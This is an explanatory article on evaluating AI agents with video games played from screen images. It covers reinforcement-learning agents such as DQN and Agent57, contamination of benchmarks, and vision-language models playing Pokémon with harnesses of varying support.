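# Real-time video games played from raw screens as tests of AI agents

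## How an agent plays a video game from the screen alone

Video games played from raw screens are used to test artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are programs that choose one action after another in pursuit of a goal. The agent receives the picture on the screen, as a human player does, and acts through the game's own buttons, keys or mouse. The method is older than today's language models. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Atari 2600 games using reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. More recent tests mostly use vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text, including commands to press buttons. A VLM needs no training on the specific game. It relies on what it learned from its general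 training data, which may include a lot about that game.

In pixel-only play, the agent learns about the game only from unaltered screen images and a short statement of goals and controls. Many well-known demonstrations are less strict. Old games usually run in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console or computer, and the emulator's memory holds exact facts such as the character's position or inventory. If a test passes this data to the agent, the agent doesn't have to work out those facts from the screen.

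### One turn of the loop

A VLM cannot press a button. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it observations, stores its notes, offers it tools and carries out its actions. The harness that Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, built for their benchmark of 1990s games is a simple one, and a turn goes like this:

1. The harness takes the current screen from the emulator as an image.
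2. It puts together a prompt: the goal of the game, what each button does, the last few screens with the model's comments on them, the model's notes, and the new image.
3. The model returns text. This contains some reasoning, an action such as "press_key space", and anything it wants to keep in its notes.
4. The harness turns the command into a key press, by default a tenth of a second long.
5. About half a second later the harness takes a new screen, and the next turn begins.

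Between turns, the model keeps only what the harness puts back into the prompt. This harness includes about the last 20 steps, so an event from 30 steps ago is lost unless the model wrote it down. Twenty steps cover only a small part of a long game. The walkthrough video of *Pokémon Crystal* that Zhang and colleagues used to measure progress runs for more than eleven hours, even though the player already knew the way.

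### The game as a partially observable decision process

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for it from operations research into AI. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, apply it to Atari games and list six parts:

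- *S*, the states. A state is the complete condition of the game at one moment. On the Atari 2600 it is the content of 128 bytes of console memory.
- *A*, the actions, here the possible button presses.
- *P*, the transitions: the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- *R*, the reward, for instance the change in the score.
- Ω, the observations, here the possible screen images.
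- *O*, the rule that links the two levels: the probability *O*(*o* | *s*) that state *s* produces image *o*.

"Markov" means that the present state and action alone are enough to predict what comes next. This is true of the game's states but not of the images, because different states can produce the same image. In Pong, for example, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a player who sees only that frame cannot tell where to put the paddle.

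A single frame may not show everything an agent needs to know, so agents also use earlier frames. Mnih and colleagues treated the whole sequence of images and actions so far as the state, but in practice gave their network only the last four frames. This is nearly always enough for early arcade games. Hausknecht and Stone looked at 49 Atari games and could not identify any that remained partially observable when the player had four frames. Adventure games can require a longer memory, because which doors open now may depend on whether the hero spoke to a certain villager an hour ago, and recent frames may not show that.

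An ideal player would carry a belief *b*, a probability for every possible state, and update it after each action *a* and new image *o*:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′) × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), with the sum taken over all states *s*.

To track the game's state, an agent would work out where its last action could have led, then give more weight to the states that fit the new screen image. No VLM harness computes this for a commercial game, because such games have far too many states. The model's notes and written reasoning are a rough substitute.

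### Perception, planning and persistence

Three abilities come up throughout the literature on these tests. The examples below come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They illustrate kinds of failure but are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

Perception means extracting the relevant facts from the image. In the shooter *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept firing at a dead enemy until it ran out of ammunition.

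Planning is choosing actions, in an order that works, to reach a later goal. In the first room of *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, the hero has to talk to a man and get a shield before he can leave. GPT-4o planned these steps correctly but misread the screen. It mistook standing next to the man for having talked to him, and tried to leave without the shield. This shows how hard it can be to attribute a failed run to one ability.

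Persistence means sticking to a goal, keeping useful notes and varying the search over thousands of actions, without looping or giving up. In *Doom II*, GPT-4o overwrote its notes whenever it reached a new area. With no record of where it had been, it walked back and forth between the same places.

A fourth kind of failure is the knowing-doing gap, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which a model correctly describes the solution, sometimes even the correct algorithm, but does not carry it out. In the same *Zelda* room, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that the door was to the lower left of the character, then kept pressing "down" against the wall. Zhang and colleagues doubt that poor perception explains this, since the prompt also included the earlier screens, which showed that nothing was changing. But noticing that two screens are the same arguably depends on perception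 too.

Tests without images help here because they rule out poor vision as a cause of failure. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used a task in which a model repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. The model had to score each option by adding its average payoff to a bonus for options it had rarely tried, then pick the option with the highest score. Its written calculation gave the right option 89% of the time. When the model then picked a different option, it wasn't because it didn't know the method.

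Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put a number on something close to this. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's belief *b* from its internal activations, and inferred from its choices a value *V* for each state. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that action *a* leads to, the gap is

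*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*V*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*V*(*T*(*s*, *a*))],

where E is the average over the states in *b*. (This *R* is a loss, unlike the reward above.) It measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best action available under the model's own belief. Over 3,194 decisions the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three cases where it hit a wall, the model had correctly reported the direction as blocked and chose it anyway. The measurement is rough: even after reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's choices in states held back from the fitting, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. Still, this was a world of plain text that waited for every move. Whatever the knowing-doing gap is, it does not take a video game to find it.

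### Contamination

Researchers publish their test questions so that others can check them, and developers train language models on as much of the internet as they can collect. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test content or material that gives away its solution. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. Web scrapers pick up the benchmark's own files. Blog posts and teaching materials discuss the questions. Later training stages use exercises that resemble the test. Some developers deliberately add test items to improve their ranking.

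A fixed set of text questions is highly vulnerable to all this, because the questions never change and the answers are short strings. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a simple check, using a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model given only "Jerica is" completes the phrase exactly, the question was very likely in its training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option on the multiple-choice test MMLU word for word 57% of the time. An option can be worded in so many ways that guessing would not come close to that rate.

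The problem persists with newer models and harder tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, on a test built from real software bugs, every leading model examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds that some base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, output complete questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

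*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions can still lead a model to the answer. By that standard, every famous game is contaminated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides and video walkthroughs exist for virtually all games and may well end up in training data.

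The claim that games resist contamination therefore has to rest on how they are played. A model can answer a leaked question by repeating a string, but finishing a game takes thousands of button presses, and the right press depends on where the character is standing at that moment. A model may have memorised game knowledge, meaning what it knows about a particular game before it starts. It may then know that it needs the shield before the door, but not that it is standing two steps too far to the right. Memorised knowledge can also mislead the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models give plausible answers that may suit games from their training data but are wrong for the position on the board.

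### The case for games

Another argument for games, besides contamination, is that choices in a game depend on one another, so small error rates add up in a way they don't across a list of separate questions. If a task allows no mistakes, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row only about 37% of the time. Most games let the player recover from mistakes, so the test also measures how well the agent recovers.

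Games also come with a natural human standard. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers craft them for people to learn and master, so they draw on things that people find easy, such as finding their way around a room. And the game keeps its own record. A score goes up or a level ends, and no judge has to decide whether an essay was good. (For long adventure games this is only partly true, since someone still has to choose which milestones count.)

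A low game score may come from misreading the screen, poor planning, a harness that gives the model little support, or a slow model, and the score alone doesn't show which. An agent that scores well in one game may not do well at anything else. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, because mastery of one game is tied to its particular screens, controls and goals.

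### Pixels, clock and unfamiliar content

The phrase "playing video games" covers at least three conditions, and a test can impose any of them without the others.

- **Pixel-only input.** The agent works from the screen and gets no text description or game-memory data.
- **A running clock.** In real-time play the game keeps going while the model computes its next action. In paused play it freezes until the model answers.
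- **Unfamiliar content.** The game is new, altered, secret or little documented, so the model is unlikely to have met its solution in training. ARC-AGI-3, which Luo and colleagues describe, goes further and leaves out the instructions, so that the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

The table gives all eight combinations. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 new minigames that can run live, slowed down or paused, so researchers can change the clock while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also has a paused version, VideoGameBench Lite. AlphaStar, an RL agent, trained only on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, so that game was highly familiar to it.

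| Input | Clock | Game | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Running | Unfamiliar | Minigames of Aggarwal and Welleck, live |
| Pixels | Paused | Unfamiliar | The same minigames, paused |
| Pixels | Running | Familiar | *Doom II* in VideoGameBench |
| Pixels | Paused | Familiar | *Doom II* in VideoGameBench Lite |
| Text or game data | Running | Familiar | AlphaStar playing *StarCraft II* |
| Text or game data | Running | Unfamiliar | A new text game that does not wait (hypothetical) |
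| Text or game data | Paused | Familiar | Chess by written moves, with no time limit |
| Text or game data | Paused | Unfamiliar | Grid world of Okcu and colleagues |

How much a model's speed matters depends on the game. *Pokémon* is turn-based. In a battle the opponent does nothing until the player has chosen a move, and outside battles little happens while the player stands still, so a model can think for a minute and lose little but time. In a shooter such as *Doom*, enemies keep moving and firing while the model thinks, and a shot aimed at where an enemy stood in the last image will miss if the enemy has since moved.

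Action age is the time between the screen image a decision is based on and the moment the action takes effect. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so a model that needs five seconds to answer is acting on a picture 300 frames old. The decision process set out above doesn't account for this delay, since its states change only when the agent acts. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and Qi, 2026) treats the need for the game to wait as a basic limit of calling a VLM at every step, one that makes real-time play impractical. Pausing the game while the model answers keeps the picture current, but it changes the test by making a shooter in effect turn-based.

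All of these tests raise two questions. The first is whether games played from the screen reveal gaps in perception, planning and persistence that text tests miss. The second is whether they resist contamination, given how much people have written about the most popular games.

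## Agents trained on games from pixels

Before VLMs, researchers had to train a program on each game it was to play from the screen. Between 2013 and 2022, RL agents trained this way matched and then passed typical human scores on Atari games. Their results showed that a network can learn to extract the information it needs from raw images if it has a score to aim for and enough practice. They are much weaker evidence of general ability, because each agent was tested on the game it had practised.

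### The deep Q-network

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) that estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible from then on. A reward *t* steps away counts for only γ^*t* of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Once the estimates are good, the agent picks the action with the highest *Q*.

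The situation *s* is a stack of the last four frames, each converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Two layers of the network pick out local visual patterns, a third combines them, and the output layer gives one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions that are valid in the game.

Training relies on an identity called the Bellman equation, which holds for the true values *Q*\*:

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)]

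The value of an action is the immediate reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation *s*′. An untrained network's estimates don't satisfy this, so training pushes them towards it. For each recorded step, the program computes a target

*y* = *r* + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′; θ_old),

or just *y* = *r* if the game ended there. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

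*L*(θ) = E[(*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ))²].

Here θ_old is an earlier copy of the weights, so most of the target is the network's earlier estimate. Only *r* comes from the game. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the steps that earned points to the steps that led to them.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and learning from them in order makes training unstable. DQN therefore stores the last million frames and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without it. To discover rewards, the agent presses random buttons, all the time at first and 10% of the time after a million frames.

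Mnih and colleagues tried DQN on seven games, with 10 million frames of training. It beat earlier methods on six of them and an expert human on three. In *Breakout* it averaged 168 points against the human's 31, but in *Space Invaders* only 581 against 3,690. A 2015 follow-up in *Nature* covered 49 games and put the scores on a common scale, where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100:

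100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN scored above 75 on 29 of the 49 games. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 0.

Each game had its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, notes that the architecture and training procedure stayed the same throughout, but that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The recipe was general and the resulting players were not. (AtariBench, a more recent test, compares RL agents with VLMs on Atari games.)

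### Montezuma's Revenge and the cost of practice

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) explains that ordinary RL fails there because the player must get hundreds of actions right between one reward and the next. An agent pressing random buttons almost never reaches a reward, and until it does, every *r* in the target is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

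The usual remedy was to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two reasons why this had only limited success. An agent could use up the bonus around a promising spot, drift off elsewhere, and then have no incentive to go back. Or it could try to go back, only for its own random button presses to knock it off the path. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, deals with both by keeping a record of where it has been. The later version, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe, works like this:

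1. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey picture, so that similar situations fall into one "cell". Keep an archive of all cells found so far, each with a saved emulator state and the button presses that led to it.
2. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those the search has seldom visited.
3. Restore its saved state, which puts the game back at that point instantly.
4. Press random buttons for 100 steps and add any new cells to the archive.

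This produces a long list of button presses that scores well, but only if nothing in the game changes. A second phase trains a network to match or beat the recorded runs using the screen, starting near the end of those runs and working backwards. During this phase the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action, a technique called "sticky actions". Without sticky actions, an Atari game responds to the same buttons in the same way every time, so an agent could in principle score by replaying a memorised sequence without looking at the screen.

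A person at a console can't restore a saved state thousands of times. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that walks back to the chosen cell instead. It averaged 97,728 points, using hand-written detectors that read the hero's room, position and keys from the image. With the same kind of added knowledge, the version that restores saved states averaged 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

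Agent57 took a different route. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained one network per game to represent 32 ways of playing, which ranged from pure score-seeking to heavy exploration. Each maximised a reward of the form

*r* = *r*_game + β × *r*_novelty,

with its own β and its own discount γ. A separate controller watched which settings were earning points and used those more often. Agent57 was the first RL agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It needed 5 billion frames to do so on 51 of them, and 78 billion for the last, *Skiing*. At 60 frames a second, that is 41 years of continuous play.

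*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent called MEME, which reduced the total to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The table shows how much training it took to make progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

| Agent | Frames of play | Time at 60 frames a second | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and similar agents | up to 22 billion | up to 12 years | 2,500 or less |
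| Agent57, early in training | 1 billion | 6 months | 200 |
| Agent57, late in training | 90 billion | 48 years | 8,666 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 6 months | 12,437 |
| Go-Explore, without added knowledge | 30 billion | 16 years | 43,791 |
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 |

The frame total for Go-Explore includes ten searches of 2 billion frames each and 10 billion frames of network training. Its score was achieved with sticky actions, while the scores for Agent57 and MEME in the table were achieved without them. With sticky actions, MEME scored 9,429 after a billion frames.

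### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not use the screen

Two AI systems from 2019 are often cited for mastering video games in real time, but neither had to interpret the screen image.

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's *StarCraft II* player, received a coarse map and a list of the units it could see, with each unit's type, position, health and other attributes. It learned first from recordings of human games and then by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind limited how fast it could act, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the official ladder.

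OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a team game with five heroes on each side. For each hero, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game from the game's programming interface for automated players. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame.

A human player has to find all this by looking, moving the camera and remembering what has gone out of view. The two systems therefore provide strong evidence about planning and fast control but almost none about perception.

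### Minecraft and Pokémon Red

*Minecraft* has no score for an agent to learn from. Players dig, gather materials and craft tools, and making a diamond pickaxe requires a long chain of earlier items. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent on online videos, which show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. To recover the missing actions, the team first paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used the recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than deciding what to do next. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned from the labelled video to predict the player's action from past frames only. The second network played from a small image of the screen, using an ordinary keyboard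 and mouse. After further training by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

DreamerV3, from Hafner and colleagues in 2023, collected diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples. It learns a model of how the game responds to actions, then practises inside that model. Luo and colleagues point out that DreamerV3 used one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model and policy for each, as DQN did for each Atari game. In *Minecraft*, it received its inventory and health as numbers along with the image, so the test was not pixel-only. The agent earned a point for each of twelve milestones leading to the diamond, and the researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game. Training took 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play.

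RL on *Pokémon Red* shows how much depends on the design of the reward. In a 2023 project, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens that looked different from earlier ones. The agent stayed near the start, where animated water and flowers kept producing "new" screens. Whidden also rewarded the total level of the Pokémon in the team. This total dropped sharply once when the agent put a Pokémon into storage, and the agent then avoided the building where that had happened, even though it needed to heal there.

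*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by Pleines, Whidden and others, describes an agent rewarded for story events, new map positions, healing and levels. The agent got through Cerulean City, which has the second of the game's eight gyms. Some of the same developers finished the whole game that year with a network of fewer than 10 million parameters, though scripts handled some routine tasks. These agents got their rewards and some of their information from the emulator's memory. People who knew the game chose which events to reward, so some of the knowledge of how to finish it came from them.

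### Why practice spoils the test

Training on a game is an extreme form of contamination because an RL agent trained on *Breakout* has practised on the entire test. Its score still helps evaluate the training method, such as how many frames it needs, but it doesn't show whether the agent can handle a game it hasn't seen. Luo and colleagues cite Atari experiments in which an agent trained on one mode of a game could fail on another mode of the same game.

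Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built Procgen to measure this problem. It consists of 16 simple games whose levels a program generates, so a researcher can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. A high score on the training levels and a low one on new levels means that the agent has learned those particular levels. With small training sets this happened in nearly every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. (A new level keeps the controls, the rules and the goal, so even a perfect Procgen result would not show that the agent could play a different game.)

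People use prior knowledge when they play a new video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues made a simple platform game with ladders, enemies and a key, then redrew it so that familiar objects lost their usual appearance. A ladder, for example, no longer looked like something to climb. The layout and rules stayed the same. People finished the original in about two minutes, but took more than 20 without many of these visual cues.

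A DQN has to learn Atari games without knowing that keys open doors or even that the world contains objects, which helps explain why it needs years of practice. A VLM may bring general knowledge to a game, such as what a ladder looks like, and a fair test can allow this. It may also have memorised facts about the game, such as that the key in a particular temple is on the left, and a test that allows these measures something else.

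### General players in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects train one model to play many games. Most rely on behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict the action that a demonstrator took. In the notation of Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, the training reduces

*L*(θ) = −E[log π_θ(*a*\* | *g*, *o*)],

where *o* is the screen image, *g* the instruction, *a*\* the demonstrator's action and π_θ the probability that the model gives to it. What such a model shows about general ability depends on whether its tests used games that were absent from this training.

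In *Scaling behavior cloning improves causal reasoning*, Yue and colleagues (2026) released an open model trained on more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play. Liu and colleagues list its results on five games from OmniGameArena, a benchmark built in a different game engine. The model averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 is the top score. On the three games that also have a listed score for random play, the model averaged 0.029 and random play averaged 0.032. NitroGen, trained on 40,000 hours of human play, averaged 0.064 over all five games. The benchmark paused between actions, so slow responses can't explain these results.

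More hours did not guarantee better transfer. A third model, GameScaling-9B, was trained on only 1,600 hours of human play and reached 0.361. These models differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Luo and colleagues describe a more informative controlled study that varied the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the model size across 120 configurations. Early in training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped them in many worlds. Later training improved them only in the training worlds and related ones.

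SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2025, builds on the company's Gemini model and follows instructions in everyday language to play 3D games by keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it on games excluded from its gameplay training, including the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a set of *Minecraft* tasks. These tests measure how well its control skills transfer, but they are weaker tests of how it handles unfamiliar games, because Gemini's general training data very probably contained a lot about *Minecraft*.

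GameWAM (2026) learns to predict both how the game will look next and which action to take. Liu and colleagues report two sets of results for it, both on games it was trained on. It succeeded 46.6% of the time on a set of *Minecraft* tasks, after training on about 300 hours of *Minecraft* data. The other results are from four maps of the shooter *Doom*, and its training included expert play on those same maps.

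Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *APPRENTICE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on nine browser games, including *Pac-Man* and *Temple Run 2*. For each game they wrote a simple expert program that reads the game's internal state and picks a good move. These programs first supplied 1,125 successful runs for the model to imitate, then graded its moves as it played, so that it also learned from situations its own mistakes had created. The finished model sees only screenshots and the state of its keys and mouse, and the game pauses every 50 milliseconds for its answer. It succeeded in 57.8% of attempts at 45 tasks, 39.7 percentage points more than the best VLM in the comparison that was not trained on these games. But these were the same 45 tasks it had trained on, with new random starting conditions. The result shows that a small model can learn nine games at once, which DQN did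 not do, but the model was not tested on any other games.

If an AI system can write games, developers can train a model on many of them and reserve published games for testing. Luo and colleagues report that Game2Player, which adapted web games into 568 practice environments, raised a model's progress on the separate GameWorld benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%.

Liu and colleagues use a coding agent that receives a description of a skill, such as aiming at moving targets, and writes a game for it, a checker that decides whether the player succeeded, and an expert program that plays with full access to the game's state. Automatic checks then remove bad games. One check confirms that a player who stands still, holds "forward" or presses random keys rarely wins. Another sets two tasks in the same scene, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, to make sure that success depends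 on the instruction.

The resulting model, Script2Play, has 4 billion parameters and learned from 150 hours of scripted play in *Minecraft* and 41 generated Roblox games. It averaged 0.640 on the five OmniGameArena games, none of which was in its gameplay training. The best commercial VLM in that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.473, though newer models have since appeared. The individual game scores are uncertain because each game was attempted only five times. For the obstacle course, the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.64. On *Doom*, which was also absent from its gameplay training, Script2Play averaged 12.92, while the much larger Game-TARS averaged 14.54. Script2Play did especially badly on a map where the player has to search for health and ammunition, because it receives one frame at a time and has no memory of where it has looked.

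This is the best evidence here of transfer to games absent from training, but those games were partly familiar in kind. Liu and colleagues chose which skills to train partly by looking at the tasks in public benchmarks, and they selected the five test games to match their training. They measured the effect of this matching by training versions of the model on different combinations of shooting, climbing and dodging games. Models trained without shooting games scored exactly 0 on the shooting test. On the climbing and dodging tests, models trained without the matching category mostly scored close to random play, although training on climbing games alone helped slightly with dodging. Adding climbing games could also hurt performance on the dodging test, where models trained on them kept running forward and fell off.

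On the *Minecraft* tasks, where Script2Play did have relevant practice, it succeeded 69.6% of the time. That was the best result among models trained specifically to play games, but two general-purpose VLMs did better, GPT-6.1 Sol (74.3%) and Gemini 4 Argon (82.7%). The developers of those two VLMs have not published how much *Minecraft* material they trained them on.

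## Public playthroughs of Pokémon by language models

The agents in the previous section learned to play from rewards or recorded play. In February 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publicly streaming a different kind of test, Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a general-purpose VLM played *Pokémon Red* by writing commands. Other developers followed with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, and by the middle of 2026 models from all three families had finished a Pokémon game.

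The streams show what a model wrote before each button press, over hundreds of hours, so viewers can often work out why it got stuck. They don't show how common such failures are, because most of these runs happened only once, and developers changed the harness between runs and sometimes in the middle of one.

*Red* and the nearly identical *Blue* were released in 1996. The player walks through towns, fields and caves, trains a team of creatures, and wins eight badges. The last cave, Victory Road, has puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. The player then faces five strong opponents in a row, the Elite Four and the Champion, and enters the Hall of Fame after beating them all.

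A player who loses a battle returns to the last place where the team healed and tries again, so a run almost always ends because the model finishes the game or the developer gives up. The interesting figure is therefore usually how long the model spent at each obstacle. Most streams measure this in steps, where a step is one turn of the loop between harness and model.

### The main runs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model on Anthropic's stream. In one run, it won three badges in about 35,000 actions. In the public run, it had also won only three when the run was abandoned after more than 200,000 actions.

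On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started a stream on which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the project. Zhang wanted to use the stream to develop a harness that could get a model through the whole game, and he changed it whenever the model ran into difficulty. Gemini entered the Hall of Fame on 2 May after 813 hours. A second run, which used a newer version of the model and kept the harness unchanged throughout, began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours.

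OpenAI's models finished *Red* the same summer on another independent stream, with a harness that also supplied game-memory data. The reasoning model o3 took 18,184 steps, and GPT-5 took 6,470 in August 2025.

In late 2025 Joel Zhang raced two models through Pokémon Crystal, a later and longer game in the series, and described the race in his post *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the Elite Four, the Champion and the hidden final opponent, in a last battle that took seven hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges. The article describes the newer model as "at least twice" as fast and mentions estimates of eight times, but any such multiple is an extrapolation because the older model had not finished.

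After critics said his harness helped Gemini too much, Joel Zhang gradually reduced that help. Around March 2026, a Gemini model finished *Blue* without the minimap, the route-planning and boulder-puzzle assistants, or the ready-made data on which tiles were walkable. It could still write its own programs to find routes.

Claude took longer. Opus 4.5 needed about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office tower a little past the middle of the game, and then spent more than 50,000 inside it. The Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be a barrier, took 8,000. The model spent another 112,000 in the Cinnabar Mansion. It reached Victory Road but could not get through. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two weeks later, and the developer restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.6 arrived at Victory Road after about 30,000 steps, less than a sixth of what Opus 4.5 had needed, and stayed there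 for months. Opus 4.7 got through and finished *Red* in May 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 and *FireRed*

In all the Claude and Gemini runs described so far, the harness supplied information about the game besides the image, so none was pixel-only play. A month after Opus 4.7's win, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and reported that it had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. The company said earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even when their harnesses gave them additional tools.

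If the description is accurate, this is the strongest result among the playthroughs. It shows, as the earlier runs could not, that a general-purpose VLM can get all the information it needs for a game of this length from the screen.

Anthropic's announcement included a time-lapse video but no protocol. Anthropic didn't report the number of steps, button presses or hours, how many earlier attempts the model had made, or whether anyone intervened. It also didn't report how many buttons the model could press in a turn or how the model kept notes. A "vision-only" harness restricts what the model learns about the game, but might still let it store files, write programs or review old screenshots. Those would help with planning and persistence without breaking the rule about vision.

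Some of the difference between Fable 5 and the models that played *Red* may come from *FireRed* being easier to read on screen. It follows the plot of *Red* but runs on a later console with a sharper, more colourful picture (240 by 160 pixels, compared with 160 by 144 on the original Game Boy). The *Red* and *Blue* streams used modified versions with added colour, which reduces the visual difference. Outside researchers have since run their own version of the *FireRed* test.

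### What the harnesses supplied

Reading the screen was the first obstacle for all the early models. The games researcher Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, described the model's problem as "What do these pixels mean?" *Research Notes*, a 2025 account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on *Pokémon Red*, described the models' ability to see the game as "Bad. Really Bad."

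Joel Zhang's first harness largely avoided this problem. It read game information from the emulator's memory and gave it to Gemini as text because, as *Gemini 2.5* explains, the model struggled to use the pixels directly. For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played about as well as before. This was an informal check on one stretch of one run, but it suggests that the 2025 win provides evidence about planning and persistence and almost none about perception.

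The harness also had two assistants, each a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own instructions. One planned routes and the other solved boulder puzzles. The route planner often used more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and found paths of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases. It solved the Rocket Hideout's floor of spinning tiles at the first attempt and also got through the Safari Zone, where the player has a limited number of steps. These results took real planning, but the planner had an accurate written map to work from.

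The table sets out the main components and which runs had them.

| Component | What it does for the model | Runs with it | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-memory data | Gives exact facts that a player would read from the screen | Gemini 2.5 Pro (screen contents as text); Claude on *Red* (labels on characters and items) | Fable 5 |
| Map or walkability overlay | Shows where the character can walk | Gemini 2.5 Pro (grid and minimap); Claude on *Red* (walkable tiles highlighted) | Gemini in 2026; Fable 5 |
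| Pathfinding | Works out a route | Gemini 2.5 Pro (separate assistant) | Gemini in 2026, except for programs it wrote itself; Fable 5 |
| Notes | Carry information beyond the recent turns | Claude on *Red* (files it edits); Gemini 2.5 Pro (automatic summaries) | Anthropic doesn't say for Fable 5 |
| Critic model | Reviews the player's actions and warns when it is stuck | Earlier Claude models on *Red* | Opus 4.7 |
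| Zoom | Enlarges part of the screen | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Long button sequences | Fit more of the game into one turn | Opus 4.7 | Earlier Claude models, which had tighter limits |
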